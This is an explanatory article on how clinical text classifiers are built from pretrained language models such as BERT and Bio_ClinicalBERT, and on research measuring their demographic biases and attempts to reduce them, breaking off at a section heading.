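# Inherited bias and silent failure in clinical text classifiers

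## How a medical text classifier is built from a general language model

A medical text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of clinical writing, such as a discharge summary or a radiology report, to one of a fixed set of categories. The categories might be whether or not the patient is likely to return to hospital, or whether or not the text mentions a drug reaction. Clinicians record much of what they know about a patient in free text rather than coded fields, so a hospital that wants to search, count or predict from its records needs a way to turn that text into labels.

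Developers rarely train a medical text classifier from scratch. They start with a pre-trained model, a neural network that has already processed a large amount of unlabelled text, and adjust it using a much smaller set of labelled notes, often from a single hospital or specialty. This greatly reduces the labelling needed but creates two risks. Associations in the earlier text, such as those between an ethnic group and certain diagnoses, may survive into the finished classifier. A classifier adjusted to one hospital's notes may also be wrong about another's while its output looks the same as usual. The size of each risk depends partly on which weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) each round of training changes.

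### One note, from text to probability

*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a classifier at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. It uses the discharge summary to estimate the chance that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. When a physician signs the summary, the record system sends the text to a server, which e-mails the result to that physician.

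On the server, a tokeniser cuts the note into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones. BERT, the Google model whose design most clinical encoders copy, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Immunoglobulin", which becomes seven tokens: I, mm, uno, g, lo, bul and in. NYUTron has its own vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, built from the hospital's notes, and accepts at most 512 tokens. Most of the notes are longer, and the software drops everything past the limit, so a detail near the end of a long summary cannot affect the prediction.

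Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors go into the encoder, a transformer (a type of neural network) that takes in the whole text at once. NYUTron's encoder has 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides, so "discharge" gets a different vector in "discharge home" than in "purulent discharge".

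To get from hundreds of vectors to one, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put a special marker in front of every text. The marker stands for no word. Its final vector serves as a summary of the text, and the classification layer works on that vector alone: for each label it multiplies the 768 numbers by a set of weights and adds up the products, which gives one score per label. For two labels that makes 1,536 weights, next to some 110 million in the encoder. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities p:

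pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classifier gives a note scores of −1.0 for "readmitted" and 1.2 for "not readmitted". The exponentials are 0.37 and 3.32, so the probability of readmission is 0.37 / (0.37 + 3.32), or about 10%. The two probabilities add up to one for any input text, which is one reason they can mislead as a measure of confidence.

Someone must still choose the probability at which the classifier flags a patient. Jiang and colleagues set it at 7%, low enough to catch more than 80% of readmissions in their validation data. The patient with a 10% probability therefore counts as a predicted readmission.

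### Counting right and wrong answers

From January to April 2022, NYUTron ran on live discharges in a trial that did not intervene in care. Jiang and colleagues report that it predicted 2,692 of the 3,271 readmissions among 29,286 discharges, with a precision of 20.58%.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | about 10,390 | about 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | about 15,625 | about 16,205 |
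| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 2,692 of 3,271, or 82.3%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here about 60%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here about 21%. Precision depends on how common the outcome is. At a hospital where only 5% of patients came back, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). Here it is 0.33, or 33 on the 100-point scale that many papers use.

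All of these measures change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen readmitted patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and NYUTron reached 78.7%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when one outcome is rare. NYUTron's accuracy was about 63% in this trial, while a program that never flagged anyone would have scored 89%.

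### Where the weights come from

BERT's encoder was trained to predict masked words. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and selected 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a mask token, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The model then predicted the original token at each selected position, using a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Whenever it gave the right token a low probability, the training procedure adjusted all the weights slightly to raise that probability. The model was trained at the same time to predict whether one sentence really followed another.

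Predicting missing words requires no human labeling, so a model can train on billions of words. To fill the gap in "patient denies chest ___", it needs some grammar and some medicine. Any other pattern in how people write can also improve its predictions, including patterns in how they write about different kinds of people, and the training does not separate medical patterns from social ones.

Continued pre-training repeats the pre-training process on text from one field. It starts from the model's existing weights instead of random ones, and it can change all of them.

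Fine-tuning trains the model to predict labels instead of words. Developers replace the layer that predicted words with a classification layer whose weights are random. They then run labelled notes through the model and penalise it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The standard method updates the encoder's weights along with the new layer's. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their model this way on up to 392,336 labelled discharge notes.

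To save computation, developers can instead freeze the encoder and train only the layers on top of it. Sometimes this barely lowers performance. On a test of finding names in news text, Devlin and colleagues got an F1 of 96.4 from full fine-tuning and 96.1 from the best frozen set-up. In *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) compared the two methods on a dozen scientific datasets and found a larger gap. With BERT, the average score was 73.6 frozen and 77.2 fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised the score from 68.2 to 79.1 for identifying relations between chemicals and proteins, but only from 84.3 to 84.9 for sorting citations by purpose. The frozen encoders had a bigger trainable network on top than the fine-tuned ones, so a weak final layer does not explain the difference.

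A frozen encoder keeps whatever associations its vectors held, including biased ones, and the layer on top can only use or ignore them. Full fine-tuning can change the vectors themselves, strengthening or weakening those associations. Measuring bias in a frozen encoder is therefore not enough to tell how biased a fully fine-tuned classifier will be. The summary vector is especially unreliable to measure before fine-tuning because, as Devlin and colleagues note, it is not yet a meaningful representation of a sentence.

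### The descent of Bio_ClinicalBERT

Bio_ClinicalBERT, the most common encoder in this field, went through three rounds of pre-training before it was trained for any specific task. The first was BERT's original pre-training. Lee and colleagues then produced BioBERT by continuing to train BERT on biomedical text, drawn from 4.5 billion words of abstracts and 13.5 billion words of full articles. They kept BERT's general vocabulary so that the two models would stay interchangeable, which is why BioBERT splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces. For the third round, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, continued training BioBERT on about 2 million hospital notes, in sequences of at most 128 tokens.

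Those notes came from MIMIC, the main public source of clinical text. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) describes version III, which covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns in intensive care at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. The adults had a median age of 65.8, and 11.5% of adult hospital stays ended in death. Software removed names, dates and other identifiers, and researchers must complete a course on human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement to get access. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes version IV, which comes from the same hospital, adds emergency patients and covers 2008 to 2019. Its notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports.

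The extra rounds of training helped on most tasks. On MedNLI, which tests whether one clinical sentence follows from another, Alsentzer and colleagues measured 77.6% accuracy for BERT, 80.8% for BioBERT and 82.7% for Bio_ClinicalBERT. On two tests of finding names and other identifiers in notes, the hospital text brought no gain over BioBERT. They attributed this to the placeholders that MIMIC substitutes for names, which meant the encoder had been trained on hardly any sentences with realistic patient names. That is plausible, but it does not easily explain the results of a similar test in 2025, where Bio_ClinicalBERT scored 74.2 and Clinical-Longformer, whose only clinical text was also MIMIC-III, scored 82.3.

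*BERT-based Ranking for Biomedical Entity Normalization* (2019) lists three separate families of models called ClinicalBERT, all trained on MIMIC-III but from different starting points. The developers of another clinical BERT, described in *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias, started from SciBERT rather than BERT or BioBERT because it had done better on several tasks. A result for "ClinicalBERT" may therefore concern a model with a different starting point from the one a hospital has downloaded.

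### Other ancestries

Beltagy and colleagues trained the main version of SciBERT from random weights, without general text, on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical. They also gave it a new vocabulary, which shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's. The new vocabulary raised F1 by only 0.6 points on average, and they suspect that most of SciBERT's advantage came from the papers.

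In *A large language model for electronic health records*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe GatorTron, a large-scale model trained from random weights. Its training text contained more than 90 billion words, over 82 billion of them from University of Florida hospital notes, but it also included general text in the form of 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia. The models ranged from 345 million to 8.9 billion weights. The largest reached 90.2% on MedNLI, compared with 82.7% for ClinicalBERT, but gained only about three F1 points at identifying drugs and adverse events.

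NYUTron was not built from a general language model. Its 109 million weights were trained only on 7.25 million notes from one health system, so any unwanted association in it must come from that system's own notes and labels. Jiang and colleagues found that an encoder with random weights needed 100,000 labelled notes to reach an AUC of about 75%, while NYUTron needed 10,000. With 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron beat GatorTron at predicting NYU readmissions, although results at that size varied widely between runs. With the full set, the two were level, at 79.9% and 80.1%, and encoders without any clinical pre-training stayed two to three points behind, which gives a rough idea of how much pre-training matters once labels are plentiful.

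Two encoders from 2025 build on ModernBERT, a redesigned general encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for a whole discharge summary. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, continued ModernBERT's pre-training on 40 million abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and the descriptions of medical codes. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, trained it first on papers and 20 clinical datasets together, then on the clinical datasets alone, though MIMIC supplied over 95% of the clinical text. On labelling patient notes with 14 conditions and traits, the base version of BioClinical ModernBERT scored an F1 of 58.1, against 25.8 for Bio_ClinicalBERT. ModernBERT with no medical training scored 48.4, so about 70% of the improvement came with the newer general model and its longer input.

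### What hospitals use them for

Besides readmission, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron to predict death in hospital, the burden of chronic illness, length of stay and the denial of insurance claims, with AUCs between 78.7% and 94.9%. Yang and colleagues propose finding patients for research studies and spotting adverse drug events.

Large generative models can also do this work, but encoders remain in use mainly because they need less computing power and suit the task. NYUTron runs on a server with two RTX 3090 graphics cards. Sounack and colleagues measured their base model's speed at about 76,000 tokens a second on a single data-centre card. An encoder classifier needs no prompt and returns only a probability for each label, which a hospital can compare with a threshold and store directly in a database.

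A few years ago, accuracy was another argument for encoders. *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines* (2023) compared a generative model of 20 billion weights with the GatorTron encoder. The generative model scored 2.8% higher on MedNLI, and the encoder scored higher on one of the classification tasks. Generative models have improved enormously since then, so that result is weak evidence now. Researchers still test encoders, though. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* (2026) includes two sizes of GatorTron alongside Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

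Because these classifiers cost little to run and have a fixed output, they are also easy to use without human involvement. Jiang and colleagues wanted physicians to supervise every intervention that follows from a prediction, but thought many operational uses, including predicting length of stay and insurance denials, could probably be fully automated.

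## What bias means in a clinical language model, and what has been measured

Research on clinical language models uses the word "bias" for three things, each with its own test. Association bias is a pre-trained model's tendency to link a group of people with certain words or conditions, such as a stronger expectation of "he" than of "she" in a sentence about HIV. Researchers can measure it before the model is trained for a specific task. A performance gap is a difference in a finished classifier's accuracy between patient groups. The third kind, which a counterfactual test detects, is a change in the classifier's prediction when only the patient's stated group in a note is changed, for instance by turning every "he" into "she".

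None of the three implies the others. An encoder may link HIV with men while the classifier built on it doesn't use that link. A classifier may give the same answer whether a note says "he" or "she" and still miss more disease in women than in men, perhaps because clinicians describe women's symptoms in words that it handles badly.

### Scoring an association

The usual measure of association bias, the log-probability bias score, reuses the masked-word task from pre-training. The tester takes a sentence with a blank for a gender word and a slot for a condition, such as "this is a 50 yo ___ with a hx of heroin addiction" ("hx" is short for history). The model gives a probability for "man" in the blank twice, once with the condition in place and once with the condition hidden as well. The second figure is the prior, and the score is

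score = log(p with condition / p prior)

Suppose the model gives "man" and "woman" a probability of 0.40 each when the condition is hidden, and 0.50 and 0.30 when the condition is "heroin addiction". The score for "man" is log(0.50 / 0.40) = 0.22, and for "woman" it is log(0.30 / 0.40) = −0.29. A positive score means that the condition makes the word more likely. Dividing by the probability with the condition hidden is meant to separate the effect of the condition from any general preference for one gender word. Testers average the scores over many sentences and check whether the male and female averages differ by more than chance would explain.

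A real difference in the scores is not necessarily a fault. Some conditions are more common in one sex, and a model that predicts words well will learn that.

### Three performance gaps

Measuring a performance gap takes labelled patients from two groups and four counts for each: true positives (TP, cases that the classifier flags), false negatives (FN, cases that it misses), false positives (FP, patients without the condition whom it flags) and true negatives (TN, patients without the condition whom it leaves alone). With N for the number of patients and subscripts for the two groups, the common gaps are

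recall gap = TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

specificity gap = TN₁ / (TN₁ + FP₁) − TN₂ / (TN₂ + FP₂)

parity gap = (TP₁ + FP₁) / N₁ − (TP₂ + FP₂) / N₂

The parity gap measures only the difference in how often the classifier flags each group, whether or not the flags are right. Here is a hypothetical classifier for coronary heart disease, run on 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men | Women | Gap (men minus women) |
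|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 380 | 260 | |
| Flagged correctly (TP) | 323 | 195 | |
| Missed (FN) | 57 | 65 | |
| Flagged wrongly (FP) | 62 | 37 | |
| Correctly left alone (TN) | 558 | 703 | |
| Recall | 323 / 380 = 85% | 195 / 260 = 75% | +10 points |
| Specificity | 558 / 620 = 90% | 703 / 740 = 95% | −5 points |
| Share flagged | 385 / 1,000 = 38.5% | 232 / 1,000 = 23.2% | +15.3 points |

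The classifier finds a larger share of the sick men and raises fewer false alarms among healthy women. Most of the parity gap, which looks like the worst of the three, comes from the difference in disease rates rather than from errors. The rates in the example are close to those among the intensive-care patients in *Hurtful Words*, where about 38% of the men and 26% of the women had a billing code for coronary atherosclerosis or other heart disease. (The paper prints the two figures under the opposite headings, but only this reading reproduces its overall rate of 32.7%.) A perfect classifier would flag 380 men and 260 women in the example, which is a parity gap of 12 points with nobody misdiagnosed. To close that gap, it would have to miss 120 men with heart disease, raise 120 false alarms among women, or do some of each.

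For this reason, *Hurtful Words* treats parity as a doubtful goal in medicine. It prioritizes the recall gap because a diagnostic tool's missed cases usually matter more than its false alarms.

Other researchers use ratios instead of differences. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a 2026 test of text classifiers at an Australian hospital, counts a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable. By that rule, the invented classifier passes on recall (75 / 85 = 0.88), but even the perfect one fails on parity (260 / 380 = 0.68). The choice of measure can therefore determine the result regardless of how well the classifier performs.

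Precision in the example is 84% for both sexes, so a flag is equally likely to be correct for a man or a woman. Lowering the threshold for women until their recall reached 85% would probably make precision unequal. When a condition is more common in one group, equalising one measure tends to make another unequal. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (2026) reports this trade-off in its own classifiers and warns that recall differences are unstable in small groups.

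### Gender associations before and after training on hospital notes

The best-known measurements of association bias in clinical models are six years old. *Hurtful Words* scored SciBERT before and after continued pre-training on MIMIC-III notes, using eight topics on which earlier health research had found unequal treatment. An asterisk marks a significant difference between the male and female scores (p < 0.01).

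| Topic | SciBERT (male, female) | After MIMIC-III notes (male, female) | Men among patients with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 0.202, 0.313 | 0.021, −0.515* | 57.4% |
| Heart disease | 0.204, 0.333* | 0.264, −0.352* | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.100, 0.251 | 0.205, −0.865* | 56.3% |
| Do-not-resuscitate orders | 0.070, 0.032 | −0.636, −1.357* | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | 1.295, 2.127 | −0.077, 0.105 | 56.9% |
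| HIV | 0.129, 0.317 | 0.616, −1.247* | 64.6% |
| Hypertension | 0.413, 0.437 | 0.440, −0.402* | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.414, −0.164* | 0.084, −0.263* | 48.4% |

SciBERT showed significant differences on two of the eight topics, both leaning female. After training on hospital notes, it showed significant differences on seven, all leaning male. If the logarithms are natural, naming HIV made a male word about 1.9 times as likely as before and a female word about 0.3 times as likely.

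The researchers explain this by saying that the model learned the gender mix of the notes, since nearly all of these conditions turn up more often in men's discharge summaries. That explanation fits HIV better than the other conditions, because men made up 56% of the study's main patient group. The male share among patients with hypertension was about the same, at 55.8%, and most patients with mental illness were women, yet the model associated both conditions with men. The prior should have removed any general lean towards men. Either it did not do so fully, or the model learned something other than how often each sex has the condition.

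The number of test sentences also partly explains the jump from two topics to seven. Heart disease had 18,000 test sentences, and a difference of 0.13 in SciBERT was significant, while painkillers had 480, and a difference of 0.83 was not. The size of the change in the scores is therefore better evidence than the number of topics with significant differences.

For race, the paper gives an example instead of a score. When SciBERT completed a note about a violent patient, it had a white patient "sent to hospital" and a Black patient "sent to prison". The example comes from a single template, so it doesn't show how often such completions occur.

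### Illnesses filled in by race, gender and age

Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023), in *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, tested race more systematically. They gave four encoders sentences such as "A woman is diagnosed with ___" and compared the illnesses that each encoder predicted for different groups. Because the sentences included no symptoms or history, this was a test of association, not diagnosis.

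The overlap score is an F1 computed on two lists of predicted illnesses. Two lists of seven with six illnesses in common would score 6/7, or 0.857. General BERT scored 0.71 between men and women and an average of 0.791 between races. Bio_ClinicalBERT scored 0.857 and 0.681 on the same comparisons. BioBERT and Clinical-Longformer showed the same pattern, so the medical models' predictions varied less by gender and more by race than BERT's did.

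The top predictions hardly changed between groups, though. Bio_ClinicalBERT ranked pneumonia first for every group except Asian patients, for whom it ranked anxiety first. BioBERT ranked malaria first for every group except men. The malaria result probably reflects what biomedical papers are about, and it shows that these outputs are far from being judgements about a patient.

Kim and colleagues then checked for two biases that earlier studies had found among physicians, who judged women less likely than men to have coronary artery disease and sent Black patients less often for cardiac catheterisation (a procedure that opens blocked arteries). They used two scores. The first was the probability of the group word in a sentence about the disease or procedure. The second was the sum of the log-probabilities of the remaining words, each hidden in turn. For coronary disease, the first score was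 higher for women and the second was higher for men. For catheterisation, the first was higher for white patients and the second for Black patients. Two reasonable measures of the same association gave opposite results both times, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about association bias that rests on a single score.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, June 2026) repeated the test on Bio_ClinicalBERT itself. It put eight combinations of race and gender into sentences from MIMIC-III and compared the model's predictions for each with those for white men. The model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black men and Black women. "Agitated" became less likely for Black patients and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men, which does not follow any simple stereotype.

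These results call for caution. The paper reports 32 significant findings in its text but lists 17 in its tables. The study used 98 sentences, but the printed test statistics for "agitated" correspond to nine sentences and those for "confused" to five. Soetan also concludes that the model mostly generated these associations itself instead of inheriting them from the notes, but the word frequencies behind that conclusion appear to come from very little text. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, as they would be in a sample of about 2,100 words.

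### Recall gaps across 57 prediction tasks

Associations inside an encoder matter to patients only if they affect its predictions. The second half of *Hurtful Words* looked for performance gaps in 57 classifiers built on the MIMIC-trained model. One predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of notes. Another 28 predicted diagnoses from all of a patient's notes (25 disease groups, plus "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease"), and the last 28 predicted the same diagnoses from the first note alone.

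The researchers froze the encoder to evaluate its vectors unchanged, then trained a small network on them. The network also received the patient's age and three scores of how ill the patient was on admission. The researchers resampled the test patients 1,000 times to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each gap. When there were more than two groups, they compared each group with the one that differed from it most.

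| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap (of 57) | Of these, favouring the group | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| White | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Black | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Asian | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| "Other" ethnicity | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Medicare | 33 | 28 | 35 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 1 | 12 |
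| Medicaid | 20 | 4 | 19 |

The paper summarises the gaps as favouring the majority group, and its uncorrected figures mostly support this, though not for language. English speakers were 84% of the patients in the main group, yet five of the seven significant language gaps favoured speakers of other languages. The gaps also favoured Asian patients, a small minority, more often than they disfavoured them.

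With 57 tests at the 5% level, about three will look significant by chance in any row, so the figures for white and Black patients were weak even before correction. After correction for multiple tests, the number of gender gaps falls from 13 to six, and only about a third of those six favour men, which reverses the headline finding. One language gap remains, in favour of English speakers. The number of Medicare gaps rises from 33 to 35, but a stricter test cannot add findings, so the two sets of figures must rest on somewhat different calculations, and small differences between them deserve little weight.

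The result for Hispanic patients is more robust, since all seven gaps survive the correction and none favours them. Specificity and parity, the other two measures, help to explain it. Before correction, 20 specificity gaps were significant, all favouring Hispanic patients, as were 18 parity gaps, none favouring them. The classifiers flagged Hispanic patients less often overall, which led to more missed cases and fewer false alarms. A single threshold for everyone has this effect whenever a group's scores run low, whatever the reason.

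The classifiers flagged patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, more often than other patients on nearly every task. They caught more of these patients' illnesses but also raised more false alarms. Most of these diseases are more common in older patients, and age was one of the inputs, so much of the difference may reflect true disease frequency. The recall gap still means that the classifiers missed younger patients' illnesses more often.

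Two features of the study's design limit how far its results apply to hospitals. The encoder stayed frozen, so the gaps may differ from those in a fully fine-tuned classifier. The labels came from billing codes that hospital staff assigned after the stay, so a "missed case" here means that the classifier disagreed with the billing code. If staff code a condition less reliably for one group, the measured gap will be wrong by an unknown amount.

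### An attempt to remove gender from the encoder

The same researchers tried to close the gaps by training the encoder to hide the patient's gender. During continued pre-training they attached small networks, called discriminators, that learned to guess gender from the encoder's summary vector. Each training step improved the discriminators' guesses, and also adjusted the encoder to make guessing harder. In effect the encoder minimised

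L(masked words) + L(next sentence) − λ L(gender)

where each L is a measure of error and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on hiding gender. The method is known as adversarial debiasing.

The debiasing had little effect. The number of significant recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to nine, but the parity gaps stayed at 25 and the specificity gaps at 20. Accuracy on the clinical tasks barely changed. A newly trained network could still predict the patient's gender from the debiased vectors with an AUC of 86.7%, compared with 91.7% before. Applying the method to language instead of gender left the number of recall gaps at seven, and applying it to insurance raised the Medicare count from 33 to 34.

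One explanation in *Hurtful Words* is that three-layer discriminators were too weak to constrain an encoder the size of BERT. The paper also raises a stronger objection to the aim of removing gender. A vector with no trace of gender pushes a classifier towards flagging men and women equally often, which is the wrong target for heart disease. Later evidence supports this objection. In 2024, *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* tested a method that strips gender from word vectors and found that it predicted clinical outcomes worse than an ordinary medical BERT. The study's own method, which kept gender and learned from changes over time in clinical-trial abstracts, improved predictions for both women and men.

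### Gaps in a fine-tuned classifier

In the more recent *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) measured demographic gaps after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Clinical-BigBird, an encoder for long clinical texts, to predict from earlier notes which patients at Cincinnati Children's Hospital would receive an anxiety diagnosis. They built five classifiers, for ages 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15, and matched each patient who had the diagnosis with one of the same age and sex who did not.

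All five classifiers missed anxiety more often in girls. The miss rate differed by 9 points on average, and by 13 points at ages 5 and 15. False alarms showed no consistent difference. A shortage of girls in the data cannot explain the gap, because it appeared both at ages where girls were 36% of the patients and at ages where they were 69%. The classifiers were poor, with an average accuracy of 61% where guessing would give 50%. The result is therefore better evidence that such gaps can exist after fine-tuning than of how large they would be in a classifier accurate enough to use.

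Ive and colleagues then tried to shrink the gap by editing the training notes. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words did not help, and the gap grew by 0.8 points. Its cause lay elsewhere in the notes. Cutting the least informative fifth of the sentences reduced the average gap by 2.4 points, or 27%. But at age 5, the gap shrank from 13 points to 2 because the miss rate for boys rose from 24% to 34%, while the rate for girls stayed at about 36%.

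Models that don't read text also show gaps of this kind. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) compared Bio_ClinicalBERT, which read the notes, with a model that used only the record's coded fields. The text model was more accurate, and it scored 56% and 26% lower on two measures of disparity between groups. A hospital that rejects a text classifier because of its gaps may therefore end up with larger gaps if it uses a coded-data model instead.

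### Changing the patient and keeping the note

Performance gaps come from comparing different people, whose illnesses and notes differ in many ways. Counterfactual tests avoid this by comparing each note with an altered copy of itself. The simplest measure is the mismatch ratio, the share of pairs in which the two predictions differ. If swapping gender words changes the prediction for 10 of 200 notes, the ratio is 5%.

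van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, ran the broadest test of this type. They took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and made copies that differed only in the patient's stated gender, age or ethnicity. They fed them to three classifiers that predicted diagnoses and death in hospital. All three had the same design and the same fine-tuning data. They differed in their encoders: BioBERT, PubMedBERT (trained from random weights on biomedical papers) and CORe (BioBERT with extra training on patient outcomes).

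To measure the influence of group i, they took the average predicted probability across all the copies for that group and subtracted the mean for the other groups:

cᵢ = pᵢ − mean of pⱼ over the other groups

CORe, for example, gave an average risk of death of 0.239 when the notes described women, 0.245 for men and 0.229 for transgender patients. The influence of "transgender" is 0.229 minus 0.242, the mean of the other two figures, or −1.3 points. All three classifiers predicted a lower risk for transgender patients. The training data contained only seven such patients, most of them probably young, so the classifiers may have learned a fact about those few people and applied it to everyone with the same label.

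Naming any ethnicity, including "white", also lowered the predicted risk of death by less than one point, so some of the effect must come from the extra words themselves. The diagnosis results were more worrying because the words "African American" lowered the predicted probability of many conditions with CORe and, to a smaller extent, with BioBERT. In practice, this could mean fewer tests for those patients. PubMedBERT, which had the highest AUC of the three on both tasks, also reacted most strongly to gender and ethnicity.

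The age tests showed a different kind of fault, in which the classifiers assigned a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at age 73 than at 74. This is apparently because they process each age as a separate token rather than as a point on a scale.

Most of the group effects were small. Differences between gender groups were about ten times as large in the training data as in the predictions. The choice of encoder mattered far more. For the same patients, the average predicted risk of death was about 33% with PubMedBERT and about 12% with BioBERT. But a one-point shift in an average could mean a tiny change for every patient, or large changes in both directions that nearly cancel out.

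van Aken and colleagues also chose not to compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes, since the records may carry biases of their own. Their test can therefore detect that a classifier reacts to a patient's group without settling whether it should. BioBERT lowered the probability of urinary tract disorders for men, which is medically sensible.

### Counting the notes that change

*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping* (Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah, 2023) counted individual changes. Its labels were better than billing codes because clinicians and researchers had read 844 MIMIC-III notes and marked the conditions in each. Its classifiers were simpler than a fine-tuned encoder. Each averaged the word vectors in a note and passed the result to a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes.

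With vectors from general BERT, the alcohol abuse classifier changed its prediction on 30 of 210 notes (14%) when only the gender words changed. It identified 76% as many true cases in the female versions of the notes as in the male versions. With Bio_ClinicalBERT, predictions changed on 7% of notes. For depression, the rates for the two encoders were 0% and 1%, so the problem depended heavily on the condition. The alcohol training set had 50 men with the condition and only 10 women, and swapping the gender words in the training notes reversed the bias, producing more positive predictions for women. The few labelled notes were clearly a large source of the bias, whatever bias came from the encoders.

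The researchers tried two remedies on the training notes. One was to remove the gender words, which had inconsistent results. For alcohol abuse, mismatches fell from 14% to 3% with general BERT. For depression, they rose from 1% to 7% with Bio_ClinicalBERT and from 4% to 25% with older word vectors trained on Google News. A classifier trained on notes without "he" or "she" cannot learn to ignore those words, so the associations in their vectors can affect the score when the words appear in a real note.

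The other remedy was to train on two versions of every note, one with male words and one with female words. Mismatches fell to 2% or less for every condition and every set of vectors, and F1 never fell by more than five points. This method requires few resources and works for gender, but it relies on clinical notes stating the patient's gender in a handful of predictable words, and it cannot correct differences in the rest of the note.

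More recent tests insert descriptions of the patient instead of swapping them. In 2024, *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* added race and gender to sentences about topics such as housing and employment, and found that fine-tuned classifiers changed some of their answers, though significantly fewer than ChatGPT did. Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, ran a similar test on messages and forum posts about HIV treatment. Their classifier, a fine-tuned version of the general language model Flan-T5, identified what kept people from taking their medication. Adding phrases such as "Black man" or "Asian woman" changed its answer for 162 of 837 sentences (19%), compared with 18% for GPT-4.1.

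That 19% is not directly comparable with the 14% for alcohol abuse, because an insertion adds information to the text, while a swap keeps the amount constant. About two thirds of the changed answers moved to the category "social situation", which covers relationships and stigma. A sentence that mentions the writer's race and gender arguably does contain more about their social situation. To separate bias from the effect of added words, a test would need a control, such as inserting a detail that should not matter. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and Bio_ClinicalBERT, but reported the bias test only for their best models, so the study gives no new figure for the encoders that most hospital classifiers use. The 2025 and 2026 studies by Ive and colleagues and by Soetan do not cover the encoders built on ModernBERT.

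## Whether bias passes from pre-training into the finished classifier

Even when an encoder holds biased associations, they may not be the reason the classifier built on it treats groups unequally. Clinicians who write differently about men and women produce the notes used for both pre-training and fine-tuning, so the classifier could learn the whole pattern from its labelled examples. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the claim that social biases absorbed in pre-training turn into harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning.

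For a medical classifier descended from a general language model, the argument has four premises:

1. The general model holds biased associations.
2. Those associations survive continued pre-training on medical text.
3. They survive fine-tuning on labelled notes.
4. What survives changes decisions about patients.

There is good evidence that general models hold biased associations. The evidence for the other three premises is mixed, and little of it comes from medicine.

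### Associations in the general model

Steed and colleagues examined RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They compared the probabilities it gave "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ works as a nurse", and found that it mostly linked traditionally female jobs with "she". They also had it complete sentences about people from various identity groups and scored how negative the completions were. Those for "gay" and "homosexual" were especially negative. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that unequal representation of groups in the pre-training data strongly influenced a model's behaviour, and that the model exaggerated the imbalance.

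Bias may come from biomedical text as well as general text. In the counterfactual tests by van Aken and colleagues, the classifier that reacted most strongly to gender and ethnicity was built on PubMedBERT, which was pre-trained only on biomedical papers.

### What medical pre-training does to those associations

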